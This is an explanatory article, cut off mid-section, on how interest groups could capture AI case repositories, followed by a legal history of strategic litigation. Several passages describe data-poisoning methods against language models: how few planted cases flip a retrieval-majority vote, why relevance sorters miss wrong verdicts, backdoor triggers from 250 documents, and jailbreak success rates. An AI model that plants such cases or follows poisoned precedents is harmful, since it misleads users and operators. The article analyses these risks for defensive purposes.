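# Capture of AI case repositories by organized interest groups

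## What an AI case repository is and what it means to capture one

An AI case repository is a maintained collection of example situations, each with a recorded judgment of how an AI system ought to respond. Developers use it to guide the system in situations that no written rule covers. The idea comes from common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States in which courts decide new disputes partly by comparing them with earlier ones. Most attempts to steer AI systems rely on general instructions such as "be harmless", and a repository adds decided examples to them. Whoever chooses or judges the examples has some control over the system, which gives advocates, companies and organized users a reason to try to add their own. Such a group captures the repository when it shifts the collection toward its own interests and away from the standard the collection is meant to serve.

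### Building a repository in four steps

The clearest worked example is a University of Washington project that OpenAI helped fund. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a four-step procedure and try it on requests for legal advice.

The team began by collecting cases. A case is a described situation, often a request to an AI system, on which someone can give a verdict. In one case, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of players across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. The game earns money from small purchases and advertisements, and the company also collects and sells user data, as its terms of service disclose. The team gathered 33 of these "seed cases" as starting points for later variations. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. According to the project's website at the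 University of Washington, the others came from case studies and case law that the team's practicing attorney knew.

In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. Most were lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts looked at the seed cases alongside five kinds of response that a chatbot might give:

- a warning that the question may break the content policy
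- a refusal, with advice to see a professional
- broad advice without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites particular laws
- a question asking for more information

An expert passed a response if they had no concerns about the asker reading an answer of that kind. The experts then discussed which facts had driven their choices, which Feng and colleagues call key dimensions. For the mobile game, they named the states where it operates, the kind of data it gathers, the wording of its terms of service, whether advertisers also collect data, and whether any players are minors.

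GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote the variations. The researchers gave it a seed case, one dimension to vary and the number of new cases they wanted. When they asked for three versions of the mobile game that differed in what the advertisers do, it wrote one where they collect no data, one where they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the game company. Little else of substance changes, so if people judge the three versions differently, the advertisers' conduct is the likely reason.

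Members of the public, hired as crowd workers, then judged the responses. Each worker received random cases with five responses each and rated every response on three five-point scales: how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm the worker, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same thing. Workers could also repair a generated case that made no sense, and the repaired version went back into the pool for rating. The researchers wanted to keep out of the repository any generated cases they considered weak precedents, which were those that left out key details or about which people had no firm view.

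The verdict is the recorded judgment of which response is appropriate. Feng and colleagues give no formula for combining the ratings into a single verdict, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough ratings. Someone has to decide how to combine the ratings and when to stop collecting them before the repository can guide anything.

A precedent is a past case that someone treats as a reason to reach the same verdict in a new case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI alignment with legal theory, starts from a similar definition in an old dictionary. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adds that a past case can look very similar to a new one and still not apply, because a critical fact differs. Suppose a new user asks about a game that mostly children play. The stored case about a game for adults has nearly the same wording, but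 a lawyer would not apply it because the players' ages differ. An AI system that retrieves the most similar cases and follows their verdicts needs some way to exclude cases like this.

### When the community writes the cases

Researchers, experts and crowd workers have separate jobs in the Washington procedure. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool in which one group does nearly everything. The organizers enter a few initial policies and cases. Any member can then write a case, vote on whether the group should allow the conduct it describes, and give reasons. Members also label each case by whether the current policy would allow the conduct. When the label and the majority vote differ, the software displays an alert that the policy may need editing, and any member may edit it.

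Kuo and colleagues tested the tool in two university courses, where students spent three days writing rules on the use of generative AI in their coursework. Some students, chosen at random, used the full tool, and the others used a version without the features for writing and voting on cases. The students with the full tool reached more consensus and supported the resulting policies more strongly. Their instructors refined the best-supported proposals into official course policy.

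PolicyCraft's cases guide people who are drafting a policy, so the tool resembles an AI case repository but isn't quite one. It shows how much the opportunities for influence depend on who supplies the cases. To steer the Washington collection, a group would have to reach the researchers, the experts, the crowd workers or the forum the seeds came from. In PolicyCraft, a dozen classmates with an agreed plan could write the cases, vote on them, and rewrite the policy once the alert appeared. Some features would get in their way. Members see other people's votes only after casting their own, nobody can edit a case once it exists, and everyone can see a policy's edit history and reverse a change. But Kuo and colleagues explain these features as aids to participation and coordination, and a bloc that had settled its votes in advance would lose little by not seeing the tally.

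### Where repositories stand in 2026

No general-purpose chatbot is publicly known to run on a repository of cases that the public has judged. The project website at the University of Washington describes its crowd ratings as a pilot with results to come, and leaves the use of cases as precedents to future work. In his essay, written in the spring of 2024, Caputo reported that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), an overview of research that applies legal ideas to AI, still lists case repositories as an avenue for research.

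Other projects have gone further in narrower settings. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates cases to provoke discussion about how a community's chat bot should behave. Six real communities on the messaging platform Discord used it with working bots, but only for a five-day field study.

Content moderation is probably where repositories are closest to everyday use. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a classifier that consults a library of safe and unsafe examples, so staff can correct its behavior by updating the library without retraining the model. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes how a database of precedents about images can serve as extra training material or as a reference that the model consults when it makes a decision.

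The most developed system of this kind comes from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social platform RedNote. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 40,000 posts that professional moderators labeled by level of risk. The system labels a new post by taking a vote among the labels of the most similar stored posts. New cases come from moderation logs, and a batch may enter the library only if moderators check a sample and agree with at least 95 percent of its labels. The paper mentions "online operation" but reports results only from benchmark datasets, so it is unclear to what extent the system makes decisions about live posts.

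Case repositories in 2026 are therefore mostly research prototypes, though some moderation systems may be in production. Methods for using repositories in training or at the moment of decision have been tested. There is no known public account of anyone capturing a repository, or manipulating one in a lesser way. This is weak reassurance, because few repositories exist, little has depended on them so far, and outsiders cannot inspect a company's internal library. The incentive would grow once money depended on the verdicts, as it does when a language model decides refund requests. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the recorded decisions on three near-copies of a borderline request raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. Evidence on how an organized group would capture a repository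 has to come from law, formal models and comparable systems, none of which is a perfect match.

### A definition of capture

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. Taken loosely, this makes any rule that an industry likes look suspicious. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, uses a stricter definition, under which regulation must repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, and the industry must have caused this through its own intent and action.

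Likewise, an interest group captures a repository when it deliberately steers the repository toward the group's own interest and away from the standard the repository exists to serve. An interest group here means advocates, firms or users who coordinate to obtain verdicts they favor, whether or not they belong to a regulated industry. A trade association could qualify, and so could a few hundred hobbyists who coordinate through a group chat.

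Capture differs from accidental bias in being deliberate. People who post on r/legaladvice are not a random sample of people with legal problems, and the Washington experts came from two countries, both with common-law traditions. Either fact could bias the repository, and Feng and colleagues themselves call for workshops with experts in non-Western legal systems. But nobody arranged the bias to win particular verdicts. The distinction affects the remedy because an interest group, unlike a biased sample, can respond to the correction.

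An interest group can work to influence a repository without capturing it. A tenants' union may argue publicly that a chatbot should give renters detailed answers about eviction, and it may recruit members to say so in a public consultation. If the judges find the argument persuasive on the standard they are supposed to apply, the union has won fairly. Secrecy is a reason for suspicion, but capture does not require it. A group can announce exactly what it is doing and still fill a repository with so many of its own cases that the judges' standard hardly matters.

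Data poisoning is a computer security term for planting or altering data so that a system that learns from it or consults it goes wrong. In the standard picture, the attacker is an outsider with no right to take part, whose entries would fail an honest inspection. The attacker may want only to sabotage the system, whatever verdicts result. Capture, by contrast, can happen through the normal procedure, with legitimate participants submitting fully accurate cases. The two overlap when an interest group poisons a repository to get the verdicts it wants.

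### Three test cases

The following examples are hypothetical. They show which parts of the definition do the work.

Suppose a repository for medical questions takes its seed cases from a popular health forum, and a patients' group notices that it has almost nothing on a rare disease whose early symptoms look like ordinary exhaustion. Members submit forty real cases, and doctors confirm the verdict that a chatbot should ask about certain other symptoms before it recommends rest. The group has deliberately changed the repository in its own interest, but this is not capture, because the change brings the repository closer to giving appropriate answers to the people who consult it. It could become capture if the group kept submitting cases until chatbots sent everyone who complained of tiredness to a specialist.

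Suppose a games company submits only true cases that favor it. In each one, the players are adults, the advertisers collect no data and the terms of service are clear, so the raters correctly conclude that a detailed answer is fine. The company leaves out the awkward cases it knows about. If the system is later asked about a game with child players, most of the similar cases it can draw on may come from the company's selection. If that changes the system's answers in the company's favor, the company has captured part of the repository. If the system reliably detects that minors are involved, or if other people have supplied the missing cases, the company has only attempted capture. Evidence that the company selected its cases this way is therefore not enough to show capture, which also requires evidence that the selection changed the system's answers.

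The third group is users who invent cases. Inventing a case is not wrong in itself, since GPT-4 invented most of the variations in the Washington procedure, PolicyCraft invites members to make up scenarios, and law teachers do it routinely. It becomes fraud when users present made-up events as real, or make a rare situation look common by reporting it under many names. It is also capture if they coordinate to obtain a verdict and the repository moves away from its standard as a result. A lone prankster who does it for fun corrupts the data but does not capture the repository. If invented reports happen to fill a real gap and improve the answers, the users have still broken the submission rules, but the definition does not count the result as capture.

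### Why the baseline is in dispute

All three judgments depend on knowing what the repository ought to look like. That baseline has to include some standard of what a good repository would contain, and people have real reasons to disagree about that. One can sometimes estimate from records what the repository would have been without the group's efforts, but this isn't enough, because a group can change a repository a great deal for the better, as the patients' group did.

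People disagree about what mix of cases a repository should contain. The mix might reflect how often people ask each kind of question, or it might overrepresent rare situations in which a bad answer does serious damage. The choice can reverse the verdicts on the first two test cases. If the mix should reflect frequency, forty cases of a rare disease are far too many, and the games company could say that most games are as harmless as the ones it submitted. If the mix should help prevent serious harm, the patients' group was right to act and the company's omissions are the problem.

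People can also disagree about whose judgment counts. The University of Washington website refers to judgment by communities, representative populations "and/or stakeholder groups", which may well disagree with each other. In one of its seed cases, a guest has hit the host and will not leave the apartment. Landlords, tenants and a random sample of adults could easily differ on how much a chatbot should say about getting him out. The Washington procedure also has experts and crowd workers answer different questions. Experts consider whether they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving a response, while crowd workers rate its appropriateness and the likely harm to themselves and others. Public participation does not remove the difficulty. Caputo describes an exercise in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gathered principles for an AI system from about a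 thousand people. Two groups of participants disagreed strongly over whether AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first, and the majority prevailed on the divisive statements. The losing side in such a vote can always say that the other side captured the process.

A company can use its own policy as the standard for judging whether its repository has been captured. Lu and colleagues had moderators label 50,000 posts under one policy, then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 posts, although the posts themselves had not changed. Suppose an outside group had lobbied for one of those exemptions. Moderators would update the repository to match the new policy, later audits would find it accurate, and by the company's standard it would not be captured. Someone who thinks the repository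 should serve the platform's users could conclude from the same facts that it had been.

Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about what counts as capture, because critics often use the word for policies they simply dislike. In the 2014 volume, Carpenter proposes that anyone alleging capture should first set out a model of the public interest that evidence could refute, then show that policy shifted away from it and that the industry helped cause the shift. A repository's operator can make this easier by publishing, before submissions open, whose judgment counts and what mix of cases the collection should have. Accusers can then compare the repository with that standard, even if they think it's the wrong one.

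## How a few cases can change an AI system's answers

The number of cases a group must add to change an AI system's answers depends on how the system uses its repository. The system can look up similar past cases for each new request, or a developer can train a model on the cases in advance, which then answers without consulting them. If a system looks cases up and follows the majority, simple arithmetic gives the number, which can be very small. The evidence on how many cases it takes to change a trained model's answers is less direct.

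### Looking up precedents

Chen and Zhang call their lookup procedure "case law grounding". It first converts every case into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how alike two cases are. For each new case, the system fetches the closest past cases. The number it fetches is called the retrieval window, which was fifteen in the main experiments. Lawyers have better tools for this kind of search because legal databases index cases by features such as jurisdiction and subject. Reddit comments have no such index, so Chen and Zhang used a general-purpose embedding from OpenAI instead.

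A person or a language model then sorts the fetched cases. A case is a "precedent" if its circumstances are close enough to support the same decision, and it "doesn't apply" if some critical aspect differs. The sorter only has to classify each case, because writing a legal-style argument every time would take too much work. A language model is given one past case and its decision at a time, and labels the case as relevant or not.

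The final step takes no judgment, because the system simply adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, it uses the decision from the closest of the tied precedents. If the sorter has rejected everything, it uses the decision from the closest case in the window. Chen and Zhang treat past decisions as a reliable source of truth, following the legal doctrine of stare decisis, under which courts stand by earlier courts' decisions.

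The researchers compared this procedure with the usual alternative of giving the decision-maker a list of written rules. In one task, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they frequented. The three communities were r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in a personal conflict. In the other task, 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. Some had seen toxic posts but had never been targeted, and the others had been. Earlier research had linked both kinds of experience to how people rate such posts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also did both tasks.

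An answer was accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done with the comment, or the average rating that the same kind of rater had given the post. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
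| Raters who had seen toxic posts but had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These large gains come from small samples. The human result for r/Coronavirus is based on a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient about doubtful comments, such as stories that may be invented, so there is less for precedents to clarify.

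The accuracy score measures only how well the procedure reproduces the existing records, because the precedents and the test cases were both random samples from those records. If an interest group had skewed the records before the researchers drew their samples, the procedure would reproduce the skew and still score well.

### Why binding precedents cut both ways

Most of the benefit of precedents seems to come from following them. After selecting the relevant past cases, the human participants also gave a decision of their own, which didn't have to agree with those cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules. People departed from the cases they had marked as relevant often enough to lose most of the gain.

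A binding precedent improves decisions by overriding the decision-maker's own opinion, but it does so just as firmly when it is a planted case, one that an interest group has added to obtain a verdict it favors. A participant who thinks a past decision was plainly wrong can avoid following it only by declaring the case irrelevant, even if it isn't.

The r/AmItheAsshole results suggest the opposite. People who read the past cases and then decided freely were 20 points more accurate than people who used rules, while binding precedents brought no significant gain. A community like that could treat its past cases as advice, which would reduce a planted case's influence. It is unclear whether many communities are like that, or how a language model would behave without the voting rule. Chen and Zhang could not fit all the precedents into one prompt for the model they used, so they tested free decisions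 only with people. Newer models accept longer prompts, but they may still follow precedents closely, as the refund decisions in the experiment by Yao and colleagues suggest.

The paper's detailed results show no consistent link between the size of the retrieval window and accuracy, although its abstract favors larger windows. Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of smaller windows by discarding the selected precedents that would have fallen outside them. In most groups, accuracy rose and then leveled off. It leveled off at three cases in one group and five in another, while accuracy in r/Games was still rising at ten. Windows of one or three gave erratic results.

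Sorting cases costs money, so an operator whose results level off early has a reason to keep the window small. A small window is also easier for an interest group to control. Under a simple majority rule, a group needs two planted cases to control a window of three, three for a window of five, and eight for a window of fifteen.

### Five cases in 10,000

As an illustration, suppose a repository holds 10,000 cases and the system fetches the nine closest to each new request. To keep the example simple, the system skips the sorting step and follows the majority, much as Xiaohongshu's moderation system does. A user sends a request whose nine closest cases all have the verdict "refuse", so the system refuses by 9 votes to 0.

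Now an interest group adds five cases with the verdict "answer", each closer to this request than any of the old cases. The window still holds only nine cases, so it now contains the five planted cases and the four closest old ones. The system answers the request by 5 votes to 4, although the planted cases make up about 0.05 percent of the repository.

Five planted cases win against nine existing ones because each planted case pushes an existing one out of the window, leaving only four to vote against them. The size of the repository doesn't affect the count, so five planted cases would also win in a repository of a million, where they would be about 0.0005 percent of the total.

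The group's task is hardest when the closest cases all oppose it. If the nine closest cases had instead split 5 to 4 in favor of refusing, a single planted case could reverse the result if it displaced a refusal. Interest groups are also most likely to be active in evenly divided areas, since those are the questions people disagree about.

However, the five cases change the answers only to requests similar to them, and a user who describes the same problem in very different words may not be affected. A group that wanted to reverse equally one-sided verdicts in 200 unrelated areas would need 1,000 cases, about 9 percent of the enlarged repository, and somebody would probably notice. But a landlords' association that cares only about eviction questions would not need to cover that many areas.

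Putting the sorting step back helps in some situations. In the earlier example of a game that mostly children play, if the planted cases all concern games for adults, a careful sorter rejects all five and the four old cases decide the answer. Rejecting two is enough if the sorter keeps the old cases, because refusal then wins by 4 votes to 3. If it rejects only one, the vote is tied at 4 to 4, and the closest case, which is planted, breaks the tie.

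An overly strict sorter creates a different problem. If it rejects all nine cases, Chen and Zhang's fallback rule applies the verdict of the closest case, which is the planted one, even though the sorter has just rejected it. The rule is reasonable when everyone has submitted cases in good faith. An operator who doubted that could send requests with no accepted cases to a person, or apply written rules to them.

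Sorting gives little protection if the planted cases resemble the request and only their verdicts are wrong. Chen and Zhang instruct the language model to judge whether a past decision is relevant, which they explain as some similarity between the two comments, but not whether the decision was right. A wrong verdict on a closely matching case therefore gets through just as a right one does. The operator has to catch it before the case enters the repository or limit its influence on the vote, for example by giving near-duplicates (cases that differ only in wording or minor detail) less weight.

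Chen and Zhang did not plant any cases, so their experiments don't show how often a sorter would catch planted ones. The 5 to 4 result follows from the voting rule and doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

### Training a model on cases

A model that learned from cases during training has no retrieval window for an interest group to fill. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train such a model, called case-augmented deliberative alignment. The method builds on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers, but replaces most of the rules with a brief general instruction and some illustrative cases.

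Their reason for using examples is that detailed rules handle context badly. In their example, an instructor wants to set a cybersecurity exercise in which students attack a simple website they host themselves. A model with a rule against writing any attack code would probably refuse to help. Examples of how to weigh such requests might teach it to consider whether the target is a controlled teaching environment and whether someone could easily reuse the code against a real system.

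They first gave the instructions to three open models as part of the prompt, without any training. Detailed rules made all three less helpful on safe requests. The brief instruction with cases worked better than the detailed rules against harmful requests, but it wasn't always better than no instructions. Under one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, the smaller of two Llama models from Meta complied with 44 percent of harmful requests with no extra instructions, 78 percent with detailed rules, and 72 percent with the brief instruction and cases. For Deepthought-8B, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, the corresponding figures were 84, 56 and 48 percent.

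The researchers trained the model on 500 harmful requests, and the correct response to each was to refuse. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its response. It lost a point for complying, gained a point for refusing with reasons, and got nothing for refusing without reasons. A further penalty kept its behavior close to the original. No one graded the reasoning, because Jin and colleagues had found that when a model refused correctly and gave reasons, the reasons were generally sensible.

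They trained two models this way, each with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On the benchmark they had used before, the same jailbreak succeeded against the Llama model 20 percent of the time, down from 44 percent. For Deepthought-8B, the rate fell only from 84 to 76 percent. The Llama model also answered 89.1 percent of safe requests, up from 88.0, and Deepthought-8B answered 91.2 percent, up from 88.8. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

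A few hundred training examples were therefore enough to change how these models handled requests they had never seen. This would be as useful to a group that had supplied the examples as it is to a developer. The study is weaker evidence about cases in particular, because the version with cases also had far fewer rules, and some of its advantage may come from brevity. Jin and colleagues did not put a model with detailed rules through the same reward-based training, which would have been the natural comparison.

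The training requests also leave out the situations that interest groups fight over. Refusal was the correct answer to every request, so no two similar requests called for different verdicts. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between safety and helpfulness is subjective and that other applications may need a different balance of cases.

Some topics had very few examples. The researchers drew their 500 requests from a pool with twelve categories of harm, taking up to 100 requests for each, but they had only 10 about elections. A political campaign that supplied five of those would have accounted for half the category. The study does not test whether five requests would change the trained model's answers about elections.

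Training also makes a planted case harder to remove. When a system looks up its precedents, an operator can see which nine cases decided an answer, delete the planted ones and get the old answer back at once. A trained model has no record of which cases led to an answer, and deleting a case from the repository doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the developer has to train the model again.

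### How few documents it takes

Research on data poisoning gives some idea of how little material can alter a trained model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed a fixed number of harmful documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data.

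The number of harmful documents mattered much more than their share of the total. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training where a developer would probably use a case repository. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An operator therefore can't assume that many honest cases will offset a few planted ones.

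The figure of 250 does not apply to moral verdicts. In these experiments, the models learned a narrow response to a trigger phrase, such as producing gibberish, and otherwise behaved normally. An interest group wants to change the answers to ordinary requests, which contain no trigger, and that is probably harder. Clean training text does not contain the secret phrase, so it does little to counteract the planted response, whereas a planted verdict about evictions would be counteracted by all the honest verdicts about evictions. Further training on clean text also weakened the effect in one experiment, and the study did not test whether the effect would persist after the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

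Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior. It also argues that attackers have mainly struggled to get any documents into the training data, so learning that they need only a few helps them less than it seems. That argument is less reassuring for a case repository that invites public submissions.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines that obstacle for web text. Developers discard much of what they collect, so someone who needs 250 documents in the final dataset has to place many more. If one in ten survived, for example, they would have to place about 2,500. Developers sometimes also have a model rewrite the text before training. Rewriting removed much of the harmful signal from crude attacks, such as those meant to make a model produce gibberish,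 but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. A verdict in plain prose is more like a planted claim than like gibberish, so rewriting might not remove it. Even if the verdict survives, a model might not adopt it.

Systems that look things up can be sensitive to even less text. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI tools that search the web and write reports. They simulated adding as few as 13 words to one page that such tools often retrieve. When the search returned the altered text, the name they were promoting appeared in 38 to 51 percent of the reports. In a test with questions about medical supplements, reports recommended a fake compound 10 percent of the time.

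These results are about recommendations, and when a tool recommends an unfamiliar restaurant, there is usually no other page advising against it. A new moral verdict, however, would often contradict older ones. These results don't show how far a language model would then favor the new verdict.

A planted text can make a building requirement look stricter or looser than it is. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, using 127 matched pairs of planted texts. Attacks in each direction succeeded 18 percent of the time, so the system did not lean toward caution. A group that wanted more refusals would have had the same chance of success as one that wanted fewer.

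The wrong answers also sounded confident. The planted texts lowered the system's accuracy by almost 22 percentage points, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues could measure the damage because they could check answers against the text of a building regulation. Moral verdicts often have no such reference, so a similar shift could go unnoticed for longer.

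## How organized litigants have shaped legal precedent

Courts offer the longest record of organized groups trying to steer a collection of decided cases. Judges in common law countries mostly rule on disputes that people bring to them, so anyone who can influence which disputes reach them has some influence over the law. Companies have used this influence to protect themselves from lawsuits, and civil rights lawyers used it to end legal segregation in American schools.

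### Playing for rules

Much of the research starts from *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter. Galanter distinguishes parties by how often they expect to be in court. A "one-shotter", such as a divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car accident, rarely goes to court. A "repeat player", such as an insurance company or a tax authority, expects many similar disputes. The purest repeat player also has little at stake in any one dispute and enough money to pursue its long-term interests. Galanter treats the two types as ends of a scale and presents the whole essay as conjecture.

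A lawsuit can produce both an immediate result, such as a payment, and a rule that later courts will apply. One-shotters care about the payment. An accident victim with hospital bills, for example, gains nothing from a rule that helps the next victim. A repeat player may accept a worse result today in exchange for a better rule, because the rule will affect hundreds of its later disputes. Galanter calls this playing for rules.

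Organized litigants shape precedent mainly by choosing which cases to settle. Courts don't have time to try every case, so they allow and even encourage settlements, which normally set no precedent. A litigant that faces many similar cases can therefore pay to settle those that would probably produce an unfavorable rule, and fight or appeal those likely to produce a favorable one.

Suppose ten customers dispute the same vague clause in an insurance policy. Three have strong facts and would probably win in court, and the other seven would probably lose. The insurer settles with the first three by paying them in full and takes the other seven cases to judgment. An eleventh customer, whose facts fall in between, then faces seven precedents against her and none in her favor, even though each ruling was correct on its facts.

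Galanter's best real example is legal scholar Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers. A federal law let dealers sue manufacturers that had not dealt with them in good faith. Few of these lawsuits threatened serious losses, but the manufacturers wanted clear guidelines for the future, so one could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. The manufacturers could fight when the facts were bad for the dealer and settle when they were good, and most dealers preferred the money to a precedent. Macaulay concluded that this tended to produce a run of rulings in the manufacturers' favor. But he also found that the law's most important effect was to strengthen dealers in private negotiations.

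Buying off opponents has limits. A lawyer for a New York antipoverty program, whom Galanter quotes, pointed out that a welfare department could prevent a change in the law by paying one claimant, but that paying a thousand would amount to changing the policy. Settlements can also act as informal precedents when lawyers share information about them, as lawyers do in car accident claims. And large organizations don't always follow their long-term interests. Insurers take some big claims to trial that they would do better to settle, because approving a large settlement could damage an employee's career.

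### The NAACP and school segregation

A repeat player does not have to be rich. Galanter names the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization, as a group that can give individuals some of an insurer's advantages. Such a group can hire specialists, wait for a case with suitable facts and plan over many years. Strategic litigation means bringing or backing lawsuits for the legal rule they are likely to produce, and its most famous example is the NAACP's campaign against segregated schools.

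The obstacle was *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to separate people by race if the facilities were equal. The NAACP's lawyers, led first by Charles Hamilton Houston and later by Thurgood Marshall, initially focused on graduate and professional schools. Many southern states had no law school for Black students, so it was hard for them to claim that they provided an equal one. A ruling would affect few students, so it would alarm the public less, and judges knew from experience what a legal education involved.

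The first major victory came in Maryland in 1936. Donald Murray, a graduate of Amherst College, had applied to the state university's law school, which rejected him because he was Black. Maryland's highest court ordered the school to admit him. The state did not take the case to the United States Supreme Court, so the ruling was not binding outside Maryland.

The lawyers needed a similar case that would go further, and they found one in Missouri. The state refused to admit Lloyd Gaines to its law school but offered to pay his tuition in another state. In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938), the Supreme Court held that Missouri had to offer him an equal legal education within its borders. This closed off the cheapest way for a state to avoid integration. Missouri then opened a separate law school for Black students. Gaines disappeared before the NAACP could obtain a ruling on whether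 the new school was equal, and his lawsuit ended.

The lawyers raised the question again in Texas, which had created a separate law school after a mail carrier named Heman Sweatt sued for admission to the University of Texas. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Supreme Court looked beyond buildings and books to the reputation of the faculty, the influence of former students, and the value of studying with people who would become the state's lawyers and judges. A new school for a small, excluded group could not match any of these.

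On the same day, the Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents* (1950), in which the facilities were identical. The University of Oklahoma had admitted George McLaurin to a doctoral program in education but made him sit apart from white students in the classroom, the library and the cafeteria. He had the same teachers and books as they did, so the separation was almost the only thing left to judge. The Court ruled that the separation interfered with his education. His case served much the same purpose as the single-fact variations in the University of Washington procedure.

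*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which combined lawsuits from four states, applied this reasoning to public schools for children. In the Kansas lawsuit, the trial court had found Topeka's Black and white schools substantially equal in buildings, courses and teachers. This finding, which would ordinarily have hurt the families, helped them because the Supreme Court could not simply order the city to improve a building and avoid deciding whether segregation itself was constitutional. The justices relied on *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* and held unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

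The sequence was less orderly than it looks in hindsight. The lawyers depended on willing plaintiffs and on how each state reacted to its last defeat. The Court's membership also changed. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died in 1953, after the first arguments in *Brown*, and his successor, Earl Warren, wrote the opinion. Galanter similarly qualifies his own theory. He expects legal tradition, wider intellectual trends and judges' preferences to shape the law as well, but only once somebody brings a case.

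The NAACP and the car manufacturers both chose cases based on the legal rules those cases might produce. If the standard is the Constitution's promise of equal protection, the NAACP's campaign was not capture, because it moved the law closer to that promise.

### The campaign against union fees

Conservative groups also learned to litigate strategically. O'Connor and Epstein (1983), in *The Rise of Conservative Interest Group Litigation*, found that these groups relied mostly on amicus curiae briefs, which are written arguments from people or organizations not party to the case. Conservative groups had used these briefs increasingly since the mid-1970s.

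Some later conservative campaigns also sponsored lawsuits. One concerned government employees who declined to join a union. In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court had allowed public employers to require these workers to pay a fee toward the cost of collective bargaining. The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, which opposes compulsory union payments, backed three of the four lawsuits that challenged such fees in the 2010s.

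The first lawsuit raised the narrow question of whether a California union could charge nonmembers an extra fee for a political campaign without giving them a new chance to object. In *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), the Court ruled for the nonmembers, and the majority also questioned the reasoning behind compulsory fees in general. The second lawsuit involved Illinois home-care workers who were paid with public funds but worked for individual patients. The majority in *Harris v. Quinn* (2014) criticized *Abood* at length but did not overrule it, holding that it did not cover these workers.

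The campaign was then ready to challenge *Abood* directly. In *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*, the teachers who sued conceded that precedent defeated their claim and asked the lower courts to rule against them quickly so that they could reach the Supreme Court. Justice Antonin Scalia died after the Court heard argument, and in 2016 the remaining justices split 4 to 4, which left the teachers' defeat in place and set no national precedent.

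The governor of Illinois filed the last lawsuit, but a judge found that he had no personal stake in the fees. Mark Janus, a state employee who had to pay them, replaced him as plaintiff. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court overruled *Abood* by 5 votes to 4. The earlier cases had laid the groundwork for this ruling, but it also depended on the vote of Neil Gorsuch, who had filled Scalia's seat by the time the case reached the Court.

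### Keeping a case away from the Supreme Court

Organized parties can also influence the law by preventing a ruling. Two housing discrimination disputes show this unusually clearly because the Supreme Court had already agreed to hear them. Both concerned whether the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits policies that harm one racial group more than others, even when nobody can prove intent to discriminate. Federal appeals courts had long allowed such claims, known as disparate impact claims, but civil rights advocates feared that the Supreme Court's conservative majority would reject them.

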